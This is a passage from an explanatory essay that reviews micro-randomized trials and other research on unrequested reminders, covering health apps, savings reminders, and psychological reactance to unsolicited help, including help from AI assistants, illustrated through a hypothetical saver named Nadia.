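In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers give half the participants an app and compare the two groups at the end. This shows whether the whole app works on average, but not whether the lunchtime prompts helped while the evening ones were a nuisance, because everyone with the app got both. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the *micro-randomized trial*, which randomizes each person again at every decision point.

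Their own example is HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks or breaks from sitting. It had five decision points a day, at the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each one, the trial went through the same steps:

1. **Check availability.** If the person is driving or already walking, or has snoozed the app, it sends nothing and records her as unavailable.
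2. **Randomize.** If she is available, the app sends a suggestion with a fixed probability.
3. **Measure the proximal outcome.** The tracker counts her steps over the next half hour, whether or not she got a suggestion.
4. **Repeat** at the next decision point.

Klasnja and colleagues first planned to send prompts with a probability of 40 percent, to avoid burdening people. They used 60 percent in the actual trial, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021). Each participant had 210 decision points over 42 days.

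The random step makes the comparison fair. If the app sent suggestions only on sunny afternoons, people might walk more after a suggestion because of the weather. When the app sends them at random, the moments with and without a suggestion are alike on average in weather, mood, meetings and everything else, including factors nobody measured.

At decision point *t*, the effect of a prompt is:

β(*t*) = E[ *Y*(*t*; prompt) − *Y*(*t*; no prompt) | *I*(*t*) = 1 ]

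- β(*t*) is the effect, in steps.
- *Y*(*t*; prompt) is the number of steps a person would take in the next half hour if the app sent a prompt at *t*.
- *Y*(*t*; no prompt) is the number she would take in the same half hour if it didn't.
- *I*(*t*) is 1 if she is available at *t* and 0 if she is not.
- E[ ... | *I*(*t*) = 1 ] is the average over everyone available at that point.

Both values of *Y* are defined for a trial that ran as usual up to *t*, with prompts sent at random. Statisticians call β the *causal excursion effect* because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule.

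The formula leaves out unavailable moments because the app never sends a prompt then, so there are no prompted moments to compare with unprompted ones. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) adds that some prompts would be unethical, such as those sent to someone who is driving, so their effect is of no practical interest.

No one can observe both values of *Y* for the same half hour. But if the sending probability is always the same, researchers can estimate the average effect over the trial from the moments they did observe:

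estimated effect = average steps after prompted moments − average steps after unprompted moments

Both averages include only available moments. Suppose people take an average of 270 steps after prompted moments and 240 after unprompted ones. The estimated effect is 270 − 240 = 30 steps, a gain of 30/240, or 12.5 percent. At about 100 steps a minute, that is 18 seconds of walking. This is an average across prompts, and individual prompts may have had very different effects. The average would also be 30 steps if one prompt in ten led to an extra three-minute walk and the other nine did nothing.

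The calculation needs an adjustment when the probability varies. Imagine that the app sends prompts more often at lunchtime, when people walk more anyway, and that there are 100 available moments of each kind:

| Time | Chance of a prompt | Steps if prompted | Steps if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunchtime | 80% | 400 | 370 |
| After dinner | 20% | 140 | 110 |

Suppose a prompt adds 30 steps whether it is sent at lunchtime or after dinner. If 80 of the 100 prompted moments are at lunchtime and 80 of the 100 unprompted ones are after dinner, the prompted moments average 348 steps and the unprompted ones 162. The difference is 186 steps, about six times the true effect. To correct for this, researchers divide each moment's weight by the probability that it would be prompted, if it was, or unprompted, if it wasn't. A prompted lunchtime counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a prompted evening 1/0.2 = 5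 times, so both times of day contribute equally to the prompted average. The weighted averages are 270 and 240 steps, and the difference is 30.

Researchers can also estimate the effect separately for different situations, such as good and bad weather or home and work, which helps them write better decision rules. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the same design to an AI system but reports only effects averaged over all situations.

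A prompt's estimated effect under one schedule may not apply to another. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out that the effect depends on how often the trial sent prompts, because people's experience of earlier prompts affects how they respond to each new one. A suggestion that adds 30 steps when people get three a day might add more if they got one a week. Nadia allowed at most two ordinary reminders a month, so estimates from a trial that sent prompts daily may not apply to her.

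The design needs few participants because it compares each person with herself as well as with others. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 people would give HeartSteps an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if participants were available only half the time.

A trial of savings reminders would lose much of this advantage. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that the first HeartSteps study had 37 participants, which makes 37 × 210 = 7,770 decision points. If users asked for help with two large purchases a month, the trial would need about 650 of them to reach that number in six months. A large AI company could easily find that many, but it would learn about savers in general and very little about Nadia.

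### Rules that change while the program runs

The first HeartSteps study collected data so that researchers could write a better rule afterwards. In the second version, a 90-day trial for people with slightly raised blood pressure, the app improved its own rule as it ran through *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that such a program needs a *state* (the information it has about the moment, such as the time of day, location, weather and recent activity), an *action* (whether to send a suggestion) and a *reward* (a number it tries to maximize).

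The researchers used data from the first 37 participants to choose which information the algorithm would use and to set its initial assumptions about when suggestions help. They also used the data to build a simulation, so they could test the algorithm before trying it with real walkers.

The algorithm has to keep trying both sending and not sending a prompt, at least occasionally, even when its best estimate favors one of them. Otherwise it can't correct its mistakes or keep up as the user's habits change. Suppose it sends three evening prompts during a rainy week, and the user ignores them all. If it then stops sending evening prompts, it will never learn that she likes to walk after dinner in dry weather.

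One common method, called Thompson sampling, makes the chance of a prompt equal to the algorithm's current confidence that a prompt is better than silence. If it estimates a gain of 10 steps with a standard error of 20, that confidence is about 69 percent. If more data narrow the standard error to 5, the confidence rises to about 98 percent and the algorithm almost stops experimenting. Designers often cap the chance of a prompt, at 80 percent for example, to keep some unprompted moments for comparison. If the app always sent a prompt at lunchtime, researchers could not estimate what people would have done without one.

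To experiment, the app has to send some prompts it expects to be useless and hold back some it expects to help. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* warns that HeartSteps cannot explore freely, because too many messages burden people, make them stop noticing the prompts and lead them to quit the app. An assistant has to be even more careful, because mentioning an abandoned career as an experiment could hurt the user, while a suggestion to stretch one's legs is easy to ignore. The assistant would also have to withhold some reminders at random, even if Nadia had asked for all of them.

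The choice of reward matters just as much. The reward can be the number of steps, how people feel about being active, or how much they use the app. An algorithm rewarded for steps in the next half hour will send a prompt even if the expected gain is a single step, unless the designers subtract something from the reward for the interruption. An algorithm rewarded for app use will favor prompts that make people open the app, whether or not they walk. Kleinberg and colleagues described this error, in which a company mistakes people's use of its product for their welfare.

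### Beyond the next half hour

In many micro-randomized trials, every participant receives prompts, so the unprompted half hours come from people who may have had a prompt that morning. This makes it easy to miss annoyance that builds up slowly. Suppose the people who walked 240 steps after unprompted moments and 270 after prompted ones are so tired of the app by the sixth week that they walk 40 fewer steps in every half hour. The averages fall to 200 and 230. The estimated effect is still 30 steps, although people now walk less with a prompt than they used to without one. To detect this, researchers need a comparison group that never gets prompts, or at least a measure of how much people walked before the trial.

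A prompt can also look more effective than it is if annoyed users snooze it. HeartSteps users could snooze suggestions for up to 12 hours, during which they counted as unavailable and were left out of the estimate. Suppose prompts add 60 steps for half the participants and none for the rest, for an average effect of 30. If the participants who don't benefit then keep snoozing the prompts, the estimate rises to 60, even though the prompts work no better for anyone. Klasnja and colleagues recommend tracking who remains available and estimating the effect separately for different periods.

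An extra 30 steps after a prompt may not add anything to the day's total either, because a person who walks at lunchtime after a message might skip a walk she would have taken that evening. A prompt can also be more useful than it appears. Klasnja and colleagues imagine a user who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar but remembers it the next day and goes without a prompt. Her walk raises the unprompted average, which makes the prompt look less effective. The half-hour step count misses such delayed effects, but trials can look for them over a day or so.

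It takes much longer to find out whether people become permanently more active. The programs in the review by Hardeman and colleagues typically ran for three or four weeks, compared with a year for Nadia's savings plan, and there was little evidence about whether people kept using the programs. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a later review that also included diet, gambling and substance use, covered 62 programs, 71 percent of which were in studies meant to find out whether the program was practical, acceptable or easy to use.

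Step counts also do not show whether a participant still wants what she signed up for. Someone who has lost interest in fitness but gets up whenever she gets a prompt counts as a success. HeartSteps let participants rate each suggestion with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but a person can dislike being told to walk at three in the afternoon and still want to get fit. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants about the goal itself from time to time, as Nadia told her assistant to do in May and September.

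## What trials of unrequested prompts found

The first HeartSteps trial ran for six weeks with 44 adults. The app chose at random whether to send a suggestion, and whether to suggest a short walk or a break from sitting. People took an average of 253 steps in the half hour after moments with no suggestion, and 35 more (14 percent) after a suggestion. If the suggestions had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 6 times in 100, so the evidence for an overall effect is borderline.

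Only the walking suggestions had a detectable effect. They added 59 steps, or 24 percent, an increase that chance would produce about 2 times in 100. The suggestions to break up sitting had no clear effect on step counts, but a person could follow them by standing up and stretching, which adds no steps.

The effect also shrank quickly. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the half-hour count. The average over six weeks was only 59, so the later suggestions must have added very little. If the effect fell by the same number of steps every day, it reached zero after about four weeks.

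Even the average gain is small. The app sent at most about three suggestions a day, and at 35 extra steps each, that comes to 105 steps, or roughly a minute's walk.

The trial cannot show why the effect faded, so it is unclear whether spacing out reminders would help. People may tire of messages because they get too many. A HeartSteps user could get about 80 suggestions in four weeks, whereas Nadia, who allowed two reminders a month, would need more than three years to get that many. But people may also lose the enthusiasm they had when they signed up. In that case, spacing out the reminders would not help, because Nadia's enthusiasm would have had five months to fade by June, however few she had received.

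### More visits to an app

Drink Less is a free app for people in the United Kingdom whose drinking puts their health at risk. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) followed 349 new users for 30 days. All of them had said they were interested in drinking less. At eight each evening, the app chose at random between sending nothing (40 percent probability), its usual request to fill in the mood and drinks diary (30 percent) and one of 30 new messages (30 percent). Unlike the usual request, every new message mentioned the users' goal, telling them that some part of the app "can help you drink less".

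| Share of days on which users opened the app | No message | Usual message | New message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 3.6% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Within 24 hours | 28.0% | 34.2% | 35.1% |

A message of either kind made people about 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 2.9 to 4.3. Over the whole day, they were only 1.26 times as likely to open it (1.19 to 1.34). The gain fell from about nine percentage points in the first hour to about seven over the whole day, so people would perhaps have made a quarter of the extra first-hour visits later anyway.

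The messages that named the aim were no better at getting people to open the app than the request to fill in a diary. This suggests that mentioning a goal may not work better than mentioning a task, although opening an app takes one tap and people may not need much of a reason to do it.

Unlike in HeartSteps, the effect did not clearly fade. The estimate fell by 0.7 percent a day, but the data fit anything from a fall of 2.5 percent to a rise of 1.2 percent. Bell and colleagues also gave 120 other users the usual message every morning and sent 97 users nothing at all. Half the users in each group that got messages had stopped using the app by day 11, while half of those who got none had stopped by day 7. Chance could easily explain this difference, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit, because the researchers had hoped to recruit 2,000 people and got fewer than 600.

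The researchers did not analyze how much anyone drank, because many users skipped the diary or filled in several days at once, which made the entries too unreliable. The messages may have led people to spend half a minute in the app without drinking any less.

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, published in January 2026, reports a trial in which tailored notifications led people with high blood pressure to use an app more, but did not make them more active in the short term or reduce the sodium they ate. The researchers suspect that greater use of the app contributed to changes they saw over a longer period, but confirming this would need a separate analysis. A company that judged its goal reminders by how many people tapped on them could have called both of these trials a success.

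### After good weeks and bad weeks

New doctors in the United States spend their first year of training as interns, and depression is several times as common among them as in the general population. NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, sent 1,565 interns messages over 26 weeks. Each week, the study's app randomly assigned each intern to receive messages about mood, activity or sleep, or no messages. In weeks with messages, interns got three or four on average. The researchers compared whole weeks, which makes their results more useful here than a step count over half an hour.

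The effect depended on how the previous week had gone. The first row of this table covers messages of any kind, and the other two cover messages about activity and sleep.

| Daily average | Effect after a bad week | Effect after a good week | Level at which the estimate changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood rating | +0.19 (after a week at 3) | −0.12 (after a week at 9) | 7 |
| Steps | +165 (after 5,625 steps a day) | −60 (after 12,100 steps a day) | 10,614 |
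| Sleep | +8 minutes (after 5 hours a night) | −5 minutes (after 8 hours a night) | 6.9 hours |

The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the harm after good weeks is less certain. When the researchers allowed the effect to follow a curve instead of a straight line, messages after good weeks had almost no effect on steps or sleep. The result for steps also depended on how they filled in missing data.

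The finding on mood is harder to dismiss. Averaged over all weeks, there was some evidence that the messages slightly lowered interns' mood, although the program was partly meant to improve it. In more than half of all weeks, interns' average mood was already above 7, the level at which messages seemed to start lowering it. One sample message told an intern that the average intern's daily mood drops by 7.5 percent once the year begins, which is unlikely to have helped interns who were doing well. NeCamp and colleagues found no effect on interns' longer-term mental health.

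Nadia's permission covers any purchase above 200 euros, whether she is behind on her savings or ahead. If savers respond like interns, a reminder would help her most when she is behind, and might have no effect or slightly discourage her when she is ahead. She could add a line limiting the permission to months when she is behind.

The app alternated between general tips and summaries of each intern's own data. There was slight evidence that the tips improved steps and sleep more than the summaries did. Nadia asked for a figure and no advice, so she may have chosen the less effective kind of message, but she is entitled to prefer it.

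NeCamp and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effects changed over the six months. They had tried to avoid repetition, and interns went an average of 16 weeks before seeing the same message twice. That may have prevented a decline like the one in HeartSteps. The effects may also have been so small that they had little room to shrink.

### Couples, parents and students

Three recent trials are too small to settle much, but each tested something the larger ones did not. *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples* (Höhener, Tobias and colleagues, 2026) followed 38 couples in Switzerland for 55 days. Each partner exercised less than 150 minutes a week and intended to do more. During the active part, which lasted three or seven weeks, each couple set a goal every Sunday and planned when and where to exercise. On randomly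 chosen days, an app also sent messages prompting the partners to support each other.

On days with a message about their own activity, people did about 11 more minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise, measured by a wrist monitor (interval roughly 5 to 17). On days with a message about their partner's activity, they did about 7 more (0 to 14). Across the whole active phase, including days without messages, the gain over the control phase was about 6 minutes (just below zero to 12).

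These effects are large for the field. Some of the messages arrived just before a session that the couple had planned a few days earlier, so the app was reminding people of their own recent decision, and a partner at home knew about it too. An assistant reminding Nadia in June of something she said in January has neither advantage. Höhener and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot, and one of the effects on self-reported exercise disappeared when they adjusted for other factors.

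The trial in Phillips, Bourke and colleagues (2026), *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial*, involved 25 stay-at-home parents in Canada, each with a child aged three or four. For two weeks, the parents got seven texts a day, each linking to a few questions, such as whether the child was sitting down and what the weather was like. If parent and child were at home and free, the parent then had a 50% chance of getting an idea for something active to do together.

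The ideas made no detectable difference to how much parents or children moved in the next hour. Moderate or vigorous activity was an estimated tenth of a standard deviation higher for parents and a twentieth lower for children, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Parents responded more as the two weeks went on, whereas participants in HeartSteps responded less over time. This was one of many comparisons over a very short period, so it is weak evidence that people become more responsive to prompts over time.

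Phillips and colleagues compared a question followed by a suggestion with a question alone. A parent who has just reported that her child is sitting in front of the television may not need a suggestion to turn it off. If the questions themselves worked as reminders, the trial would have understated the effect of contacting parents compared with not contacting them.

Ikegaya, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Personalized Intervention Criteria in a Mobile Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention*, tested whether prompts work better when their triggers fit the person. Twenty-eight university students in Japan wore an activity tracker for two weeks and received prompts only in the second. Every hour, the system checked how far each student had moved and how long they had sat. Half the students got an email, such as "Would you like to take a walk?", when both figures were unusually poor compared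 with their own first week. The other half got one when the figures were poor compared with thresholds taken from a different group of students. The personal distance thresholds ranged from 18 to 294 meters an hour, while the uniform threshold was 139.

In both groups, students moved more in the hour after an email than in the hour before it, and the increase in steps was larger with personal thresholds. But Ikegaya and colleagues had no comparison hours in which a student met the conditions for an email but didn't get one. A student who normally takes 400 steps an hour but takes only 20 during an hour-long lecture will probably take more in the next hour even without an email.

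This problem could explain why the personal thresholds looked better. They select hours when a student is unusually inactive by her own standards, so her next hour is likely to return to a much higher normal level. A uniform threshold also includes students who are always inactive, and their next hour will look like the last one. Over the whole week, neither group became significantly more active than in the week without prompts.

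### The next hour and the next six months

The VALENTINE study in Michigan followed people starting rehabilitation for heart disease. Everyone got a smartwatch, and a randomly chosen half also got an app and text messages. The researchers randomized the individual messages within that half as well, so the study has results for each message and for the program as a whole.

In *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (2024), Golbus, Shi and colleagues analyzed the messages sent to 108 patients over six months. Four times a day, the system randomly selected whether to send a message suggesting light activity. It sent about one a day on average. The table gives the change in steps over the next hour, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

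| Period | Apple Watch users | Fitbit users |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | +10% (−1% to +20%) | +17% (+7% to +28%) |
| Days 31–120 | +1% (−4% to +5%) | No detectable effect |
| Days 121–182 | +6% (0% to +11%) | No detectable effect |

As in HeartSteps, the messages worked best in the first month, even though these patients got far fewer of them, counting separate messages about planning exercise. If people stopped responding after a certain number of messages, the patients should have kept responding for longer than the HeartSteps users did. They mostly didn't, which is some evidence that time since signing up matters too, though heart patients differ from HeartSteps users in many other ways. The small recovery at the end, seen only among Apple Watch users, is hard to explain.

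After six months, the whole program did no better than the watch alone. *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* (Golbus, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared 220 patients with and without the app and messages. Apple Watch users with the program had increased the distance they could walk in six minutes by 31 meters more than those without it (−8 to 70), and Fitbit users with the program had gained 7 meters less (−63 to 48). Neither difference is distinguishable from no effect, and daily step counts were no better. Fitbit users with the program had been ahead by 66 meters at three months (16 to 115), but they had lost that advantage by six months.

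The patients without the program could also check their steps on their wrist whenever they liked, the equivalent of the savings page in Nadia's case. The trial therefore tested whether messages add anything to information that people can check for themselves, which matters to someone who favors waiting to be asked. After six months, there was no sign that they did, but more patients than expected missed the final walking test, so the researchers could have overlooked a moderate benefit.

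Making the messages more personal did not help either. In *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same trial, about half the messages used the patient's preferred name. Apple Watch users responded about 1 percent less to those messages, with an interval from 7 percent less to 4 percent more. Time of day and day of the week made no consistent difference. An assistant could, however, make a prompt more personal than a first name does by quoting Nadia's own reasons for wanting the course.

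*Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* (Fiedler, Bergmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of well-timed programs. Five of the 14 randomized trials found that the program made people more active than a control group. If none of the programs worked, chance would produce about one such result, so at least some of them probably have some effect. Of the 15 studies that checked again later, two found a lasting gain in activity and three found a lasting gain in quality of life. The reviewers rated four of the 45 studies as strong and 26 as weak.

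Counting successes this way is crude because a small trial can easily miss a real effect and reviewers have to decide what counts as a success. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, an August 2026 review of programs for people with chronic diseases, lists three randomized trials with early evidence of benefit. According to the review, one of them, VALENTINE, raised steps in the hour after a message during the first 30 days. But the patients were no fitter at six months, which the tally does not show.

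Höhener and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found moderate to large benefits from such programs across health behaviors in general, but they describe the evidence on physical activity as mixed. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gives continuing doubt about whether the programs work as the reason for reviewing the field again.

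### Coaches built on language models

HeartSteps, VALENTINE and the trials with interns, drinkers and parents all used sets of messages that people had written in advance. A language model can write a new message each time and discuss the user's reply, which might keep people interested for longer.

Bloom, an app from researchers at Stanford University, combines a coach built on a language model with familiar features for planning and tracking exercise. In *Bloom*, Jörke and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to use either the full app or a version without the language model for four weeks. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, and the share of people who met the recommended weekly amount of exercise roughly doubled in each. But those with the coach reported enjoying exercise more, believing more strongly in its benefits and being kinder to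 themselves about it.

The trial was too small and short to show whether those attitudes would eventually lead people to exercise more. Both groups improved, so researchers running a similar study without a control group might well have credited the coach with the whole increase.

The Bloom trial also does not isolate the effect of the assistant speaking first, because the two groups differed in whether they had a language model to talk to. To test that effect, researchers would need to give everyone the same coach, which would answer whenever a user approached it, and randomize only whether it starts a conversation on a given day. Without that comparison, a company cannot tell whether users of a proactive coach benefit from its unprompted messages or from conversations they would have started themselves.

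### Reminders that name a goal

In PAUL, a Dutch exercise app, people set their own long-term goal for walking or running, whereas most of the health trials above promoted a behavior that researchers had chosen. Some of the app's reminders showed people how close they were to their goal. *Just-in-Time Prompts for Running, Walking, and Performing Strength Exercises* (Sporrel, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a four-week trial of two versions of the app with 23 adults. The first version learned when to send reminders, and the second sent them at random times. Participants said they enjoyed exercise more by the end, but their measured activity did not clearly change. A fault kept the first version from sending any reminders until the last week. Even without the fault, the trial could not have shown what the reminders achieved, because both versions were meant to send them.

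The best evidence for Nadia's case comes from banks. *Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with three banks, in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines. The banks sent reminders to a random selection of clients who had recently opened accounts that committed them to saving a certain amount by a certain date. Clients who got reminders were somewhat more likely to keep their commitment and saved about 6 percent more.

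Messages that mentioned both what the client was saving for and the bank's financial reward for reaching the target worked particularly well. Stressing what the client would gain rather than what she would lose made no significant difference, and extra reminders late in the program did not seem to add anything. These results support Nadia's choice to have the assistant name the course and to limit how often it does so. The evidence is weaker for her case, though, because the assistant would not be offering her a bonus.

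Karlan and colleagues attribute the result to attention. People think about everyday spending all the time but tend to overlook large, unusual expenses until they arrive, so they save too little for them. A reminder brings the future expense back to mind. A nursing course is such an expense, and defenders of speaking up care most about this kind of forgetting. The Green Bank's home visits also encouraged people to save toward goals but had no clear effect, so reminders about saving do not work everywhere.

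A 6 percent gain on Nadia's plan would be 360 euros over the year. That is less than half the price of her weekend, but a message costs the company almost nothing to send and takes her a few seconds to read.

*I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) tested reminders of much shorter-term goals in 58 university students who used Facebook. One group had to say what they had come to do and then got reminders of it while they browsed. A second group lost the newsfeed, and a control group got only a white background. The researchers recorded Facebook use for six weeks and applied the changes during the middle two. Both the reminders and removing the newsfeed helped students stay on task, though students often found the reminders annoying.

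Here the goal was minutes old and concerned the same visit, so nobody had to guess whether the student still held it. The reminder also arrived while the student was distracted. An assistant could work from a similarly recent goal by asking Nadia what she wants from a flight search before starting it. But that question would be about her request, and the nursing course would come up only if she mentioned it.

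### Volunteers and everyone else

Even real effects in this field are small. NeCamp and colleagues found that most of theirs were between 0.05 and 0.15 of a standard deviation, and they list three earlier micro-randomized trials with effects from 0.07 to 0.2. If the amount Nadia saves varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 200 euros, an effect of 0.1 would add 20 euros a month, or 240 over the year. That would be worth having if it lasted, but HeartSteps and VALENTINE suggest that a designer should plan for much of the effect to disappear after the first month.

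These results also come almost entirely from volunteers. Of 5,233 new interns invited, 2,134 joined, as did about half of the eligible heart patients. Drink Less users had downloaded an app for cutting down on alcohol, yet 40 percent of those approached did not consent. Participants often got something in return, such as a free tracker and up to 125 dollars for the interns.

Someone who once told an assistant about a goal has done much less to commit to it than the clients in the three banks. As a rough illustration, suppose an assistant reminds every user who has mentioned saving, but only 28 percent of them are as committed as those clients. The 28 percent figure is the share of the Green Bank's clients who accepted its locked account. If the other users ignore the reminders and all users save similar amounts, the average gain falls from 6 percent to 0.28 × 6, or about 1.7 percent.

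The participants in one trial were more like these less committed people. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults* (Oba, Moriishi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 40 adults in Japan who did not exercise regularly. The recruitment advertisement described a study of psychology and behavior in daily life and did not offer help with getting fit. For four weeks, everyone wore a tracker and answered questions three times a day about the weather, where they were and who was with them. From the second week, half also got suggestions based on their answers, such as weeding the garden on a dry day at home.

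The suggestions did not significantly increase steps, reported exercise or motivation. But people who got them spent about 16 more minutes (4 to 28) at a heart rate that indicates at least moderate effort, perhaps because chores like scrubbing a bath are tiring but involve few steps. Only about half said they were willing to continue. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations, several times the usual effect of such messages, so it can't show that prompts fail with people who never asked for them.

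Reminders could also help some users more than they help study volunteers. People who have joined a study and wear a tracker are already thinking about exercise, so a reminder adds little. A user who still wants to be a nurse but has not thought about the course since March has more to gain from a one-sentence reminder, if Karlan and colleagues are right about attention. Users who have abandoned the goal have nothing to gain. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if some people benefited a good deal.

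Researchers could test unrequested reminders by taking people who stated a goal several months ago and having an assistant mention it to a random half of them. Later, they would ask both halves whether they still wanted the goal and what they had done about it. Getting consent would be difficult, because telling participants which goal the study is about would already remind them of it. The researchers would have to ask for a more general permission, perhaps when users first sign up, and the results would still cover only those who agreed.

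## When unrequested help provokes resistance

Those trials mostly report average effects, which may not show that some people do the opposite of what a message suggests. Nadia could read that the trip costs 15 percent of her course fund, resent the comment and book a more expensive hotel. Psychologists have studied reactions like this since the 1960s, and some have recently begun to test whether AI assistants provoke them.

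### Brehm's theory of reactance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people value their freedom to choose and push back when something threatens it. He called the urge to restore a threatened freedom *reactance*. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, divides the theory into four parts, which in Nadia's case would be:

1. **A freedom.** Nadia believes she can spend her money on a weekend away. If she did not believe this, nothing could threaten the freedom.
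2. **A threat.** Something makes the freedom harder to exercise. Attempts at persuasion are a common example.
3. **Reactance.** She enters an unpleasant state that pushes her to act. The more the freedom matters to her, the stronger it is.
4. **Restoration.** She tries to get the freedom back, either directly, by doing what the message discouraged, or indirectly. She might like the trip more than before, think less of the assistant, or spend the money on something else.

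Researchers call direct restoration the boomerang effect. Indirect restoration is harder for a company to see. For example, Nadia might give up the trip after reading the reminder and then stop telling the assistant about her plans. Based on its booking records, the company would count the reminder as a success.

Brehm did not think reactance could be measured directly. Researchers inferred it from its effects, which made it a convenient explanation whenever a message failed. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tried to measure it by having participants read a message about flossing or drinking, rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and write down what they had been thinking. Research assistants then counted the thoughts that argued against the message. Anger and counter-arguments contributed about equally to reactance and were so closely linked that the best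 model combined them into one state. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants also supported this "intertwined" model. His finding supports measuring reactance this way, but it does not show how often a reminder causes it.

The measure also picks up other kinds of annoyance. In *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, insults and poor arguments produced the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts. If the assistant got Nadia's balance wrong, she could be furious without feeling that it had threatened her freedom. Researchers therefore also ask people whether they agree with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." People also resist messages for reasons that have little to do with freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists two, reluctance to change and concern about deception.

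Forceful wording tends to provoke reactance, but the average effect is modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between more controlling language and reactance, so wording explained about 4 percent of the variation between people. Angrier people were less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. A separate meta-analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard covered 35 studies and 10,658 people. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they also found reactance made people harder to persuade, but the link was fairly weak and the results varied widely between experiments.

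These meta-analyses compare forceful messages with gentler ones. To learn whether unrequested messages annoy people even when gently worded, researchers have to compare them with requested help or with no message at all.

### Recommendations against a first preference

In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann report four experiments on unrequested advice. Consumers formed a first impression of several options and then received a recommendation from an expert or a software agent. When the recommendation contradicted their first impression, some people deliberately went against it rather than just ignoring it, which made them more likely to choose the option they had first preferred.

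A goal reminder during a flight search comes at a similar moment, because Nadia has just decided she would like to go away. But the experts and agents in these experiments gave their own opinions about which option was better. The sentence under Nadia's fares mentions a plan she made herself and doesn't recommend anything. She may still read it as a recommendation, since an assistant with no view about the trip would have little reason to bring up the course.

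The experiments also show that resistance depends on whether people agree with the advice. If Nadia already has doubts about the trip, a reminder supports what she was thinking, so she has less reason to resist it. The same reminder could therefore help a hesitant user but strengthen a determined user's resolve.

### Help that implies a shortcoming

An offer of help can hurt even when the recipient remains free to choose. The recipient may feel *self-threat*, the sense that the offer implies they are less competent or independent. Tsai argues that unrequested reasons can express distrust, and self-threat describes how the recipient may experience this.

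*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments on unrequested help with full-time workers in the United States. All participants read a short story in which they were preparing a presentation at work. In the first experiment, with 761 participants, the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In half of the stories the participant asked for help, and in the other half the helper spoke first, saying "Hey, let me help you with this."

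The second experiment had 571 participants and used an invented PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. One group asked it for help. In a second group, it offered to help and waited for an answer. In a third, it had already written a draft without asking. Participants answered five questions about self-threat, such as whether the add-on made them question their competence. They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, how likely they were to use the add-on again and how much they expected to gain from it.

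| Helper | How the help began | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | On request | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80 |
| Colleague | Unrequested offer | 2.83 | 5.46 | 73 |
| ChatGPT | On request | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested offer | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57 |
| PPointAI | On request | 2.47 | 5.38 | 59 |
| PPointAI | Unrequested offer | 2.93 | 4.88 | 52 |
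| PPointAI | Given automatically | 2.84 | 5.08 | 56 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison. In the first experiment, an unrequested offer raised self-threat by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from Taylor, a colleague, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation when it came from ChatGPT. The increase was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people found its help more threatening than Taylor's even when they had asked for it. Harari and Amir suggest that help from colleagues is easier to accept because they can return a favor, and that this does not apply to software. If so, an assistant that waits to be asked avoids only some of the discomfort.

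Asking first did not reduce self-threat in the second experiment. Offering help raised self-threat by about 0.35 standard deviations, and giving it automatically raised it by about 0.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people reacted to the help being unrequested, whether or not they could turn it down.

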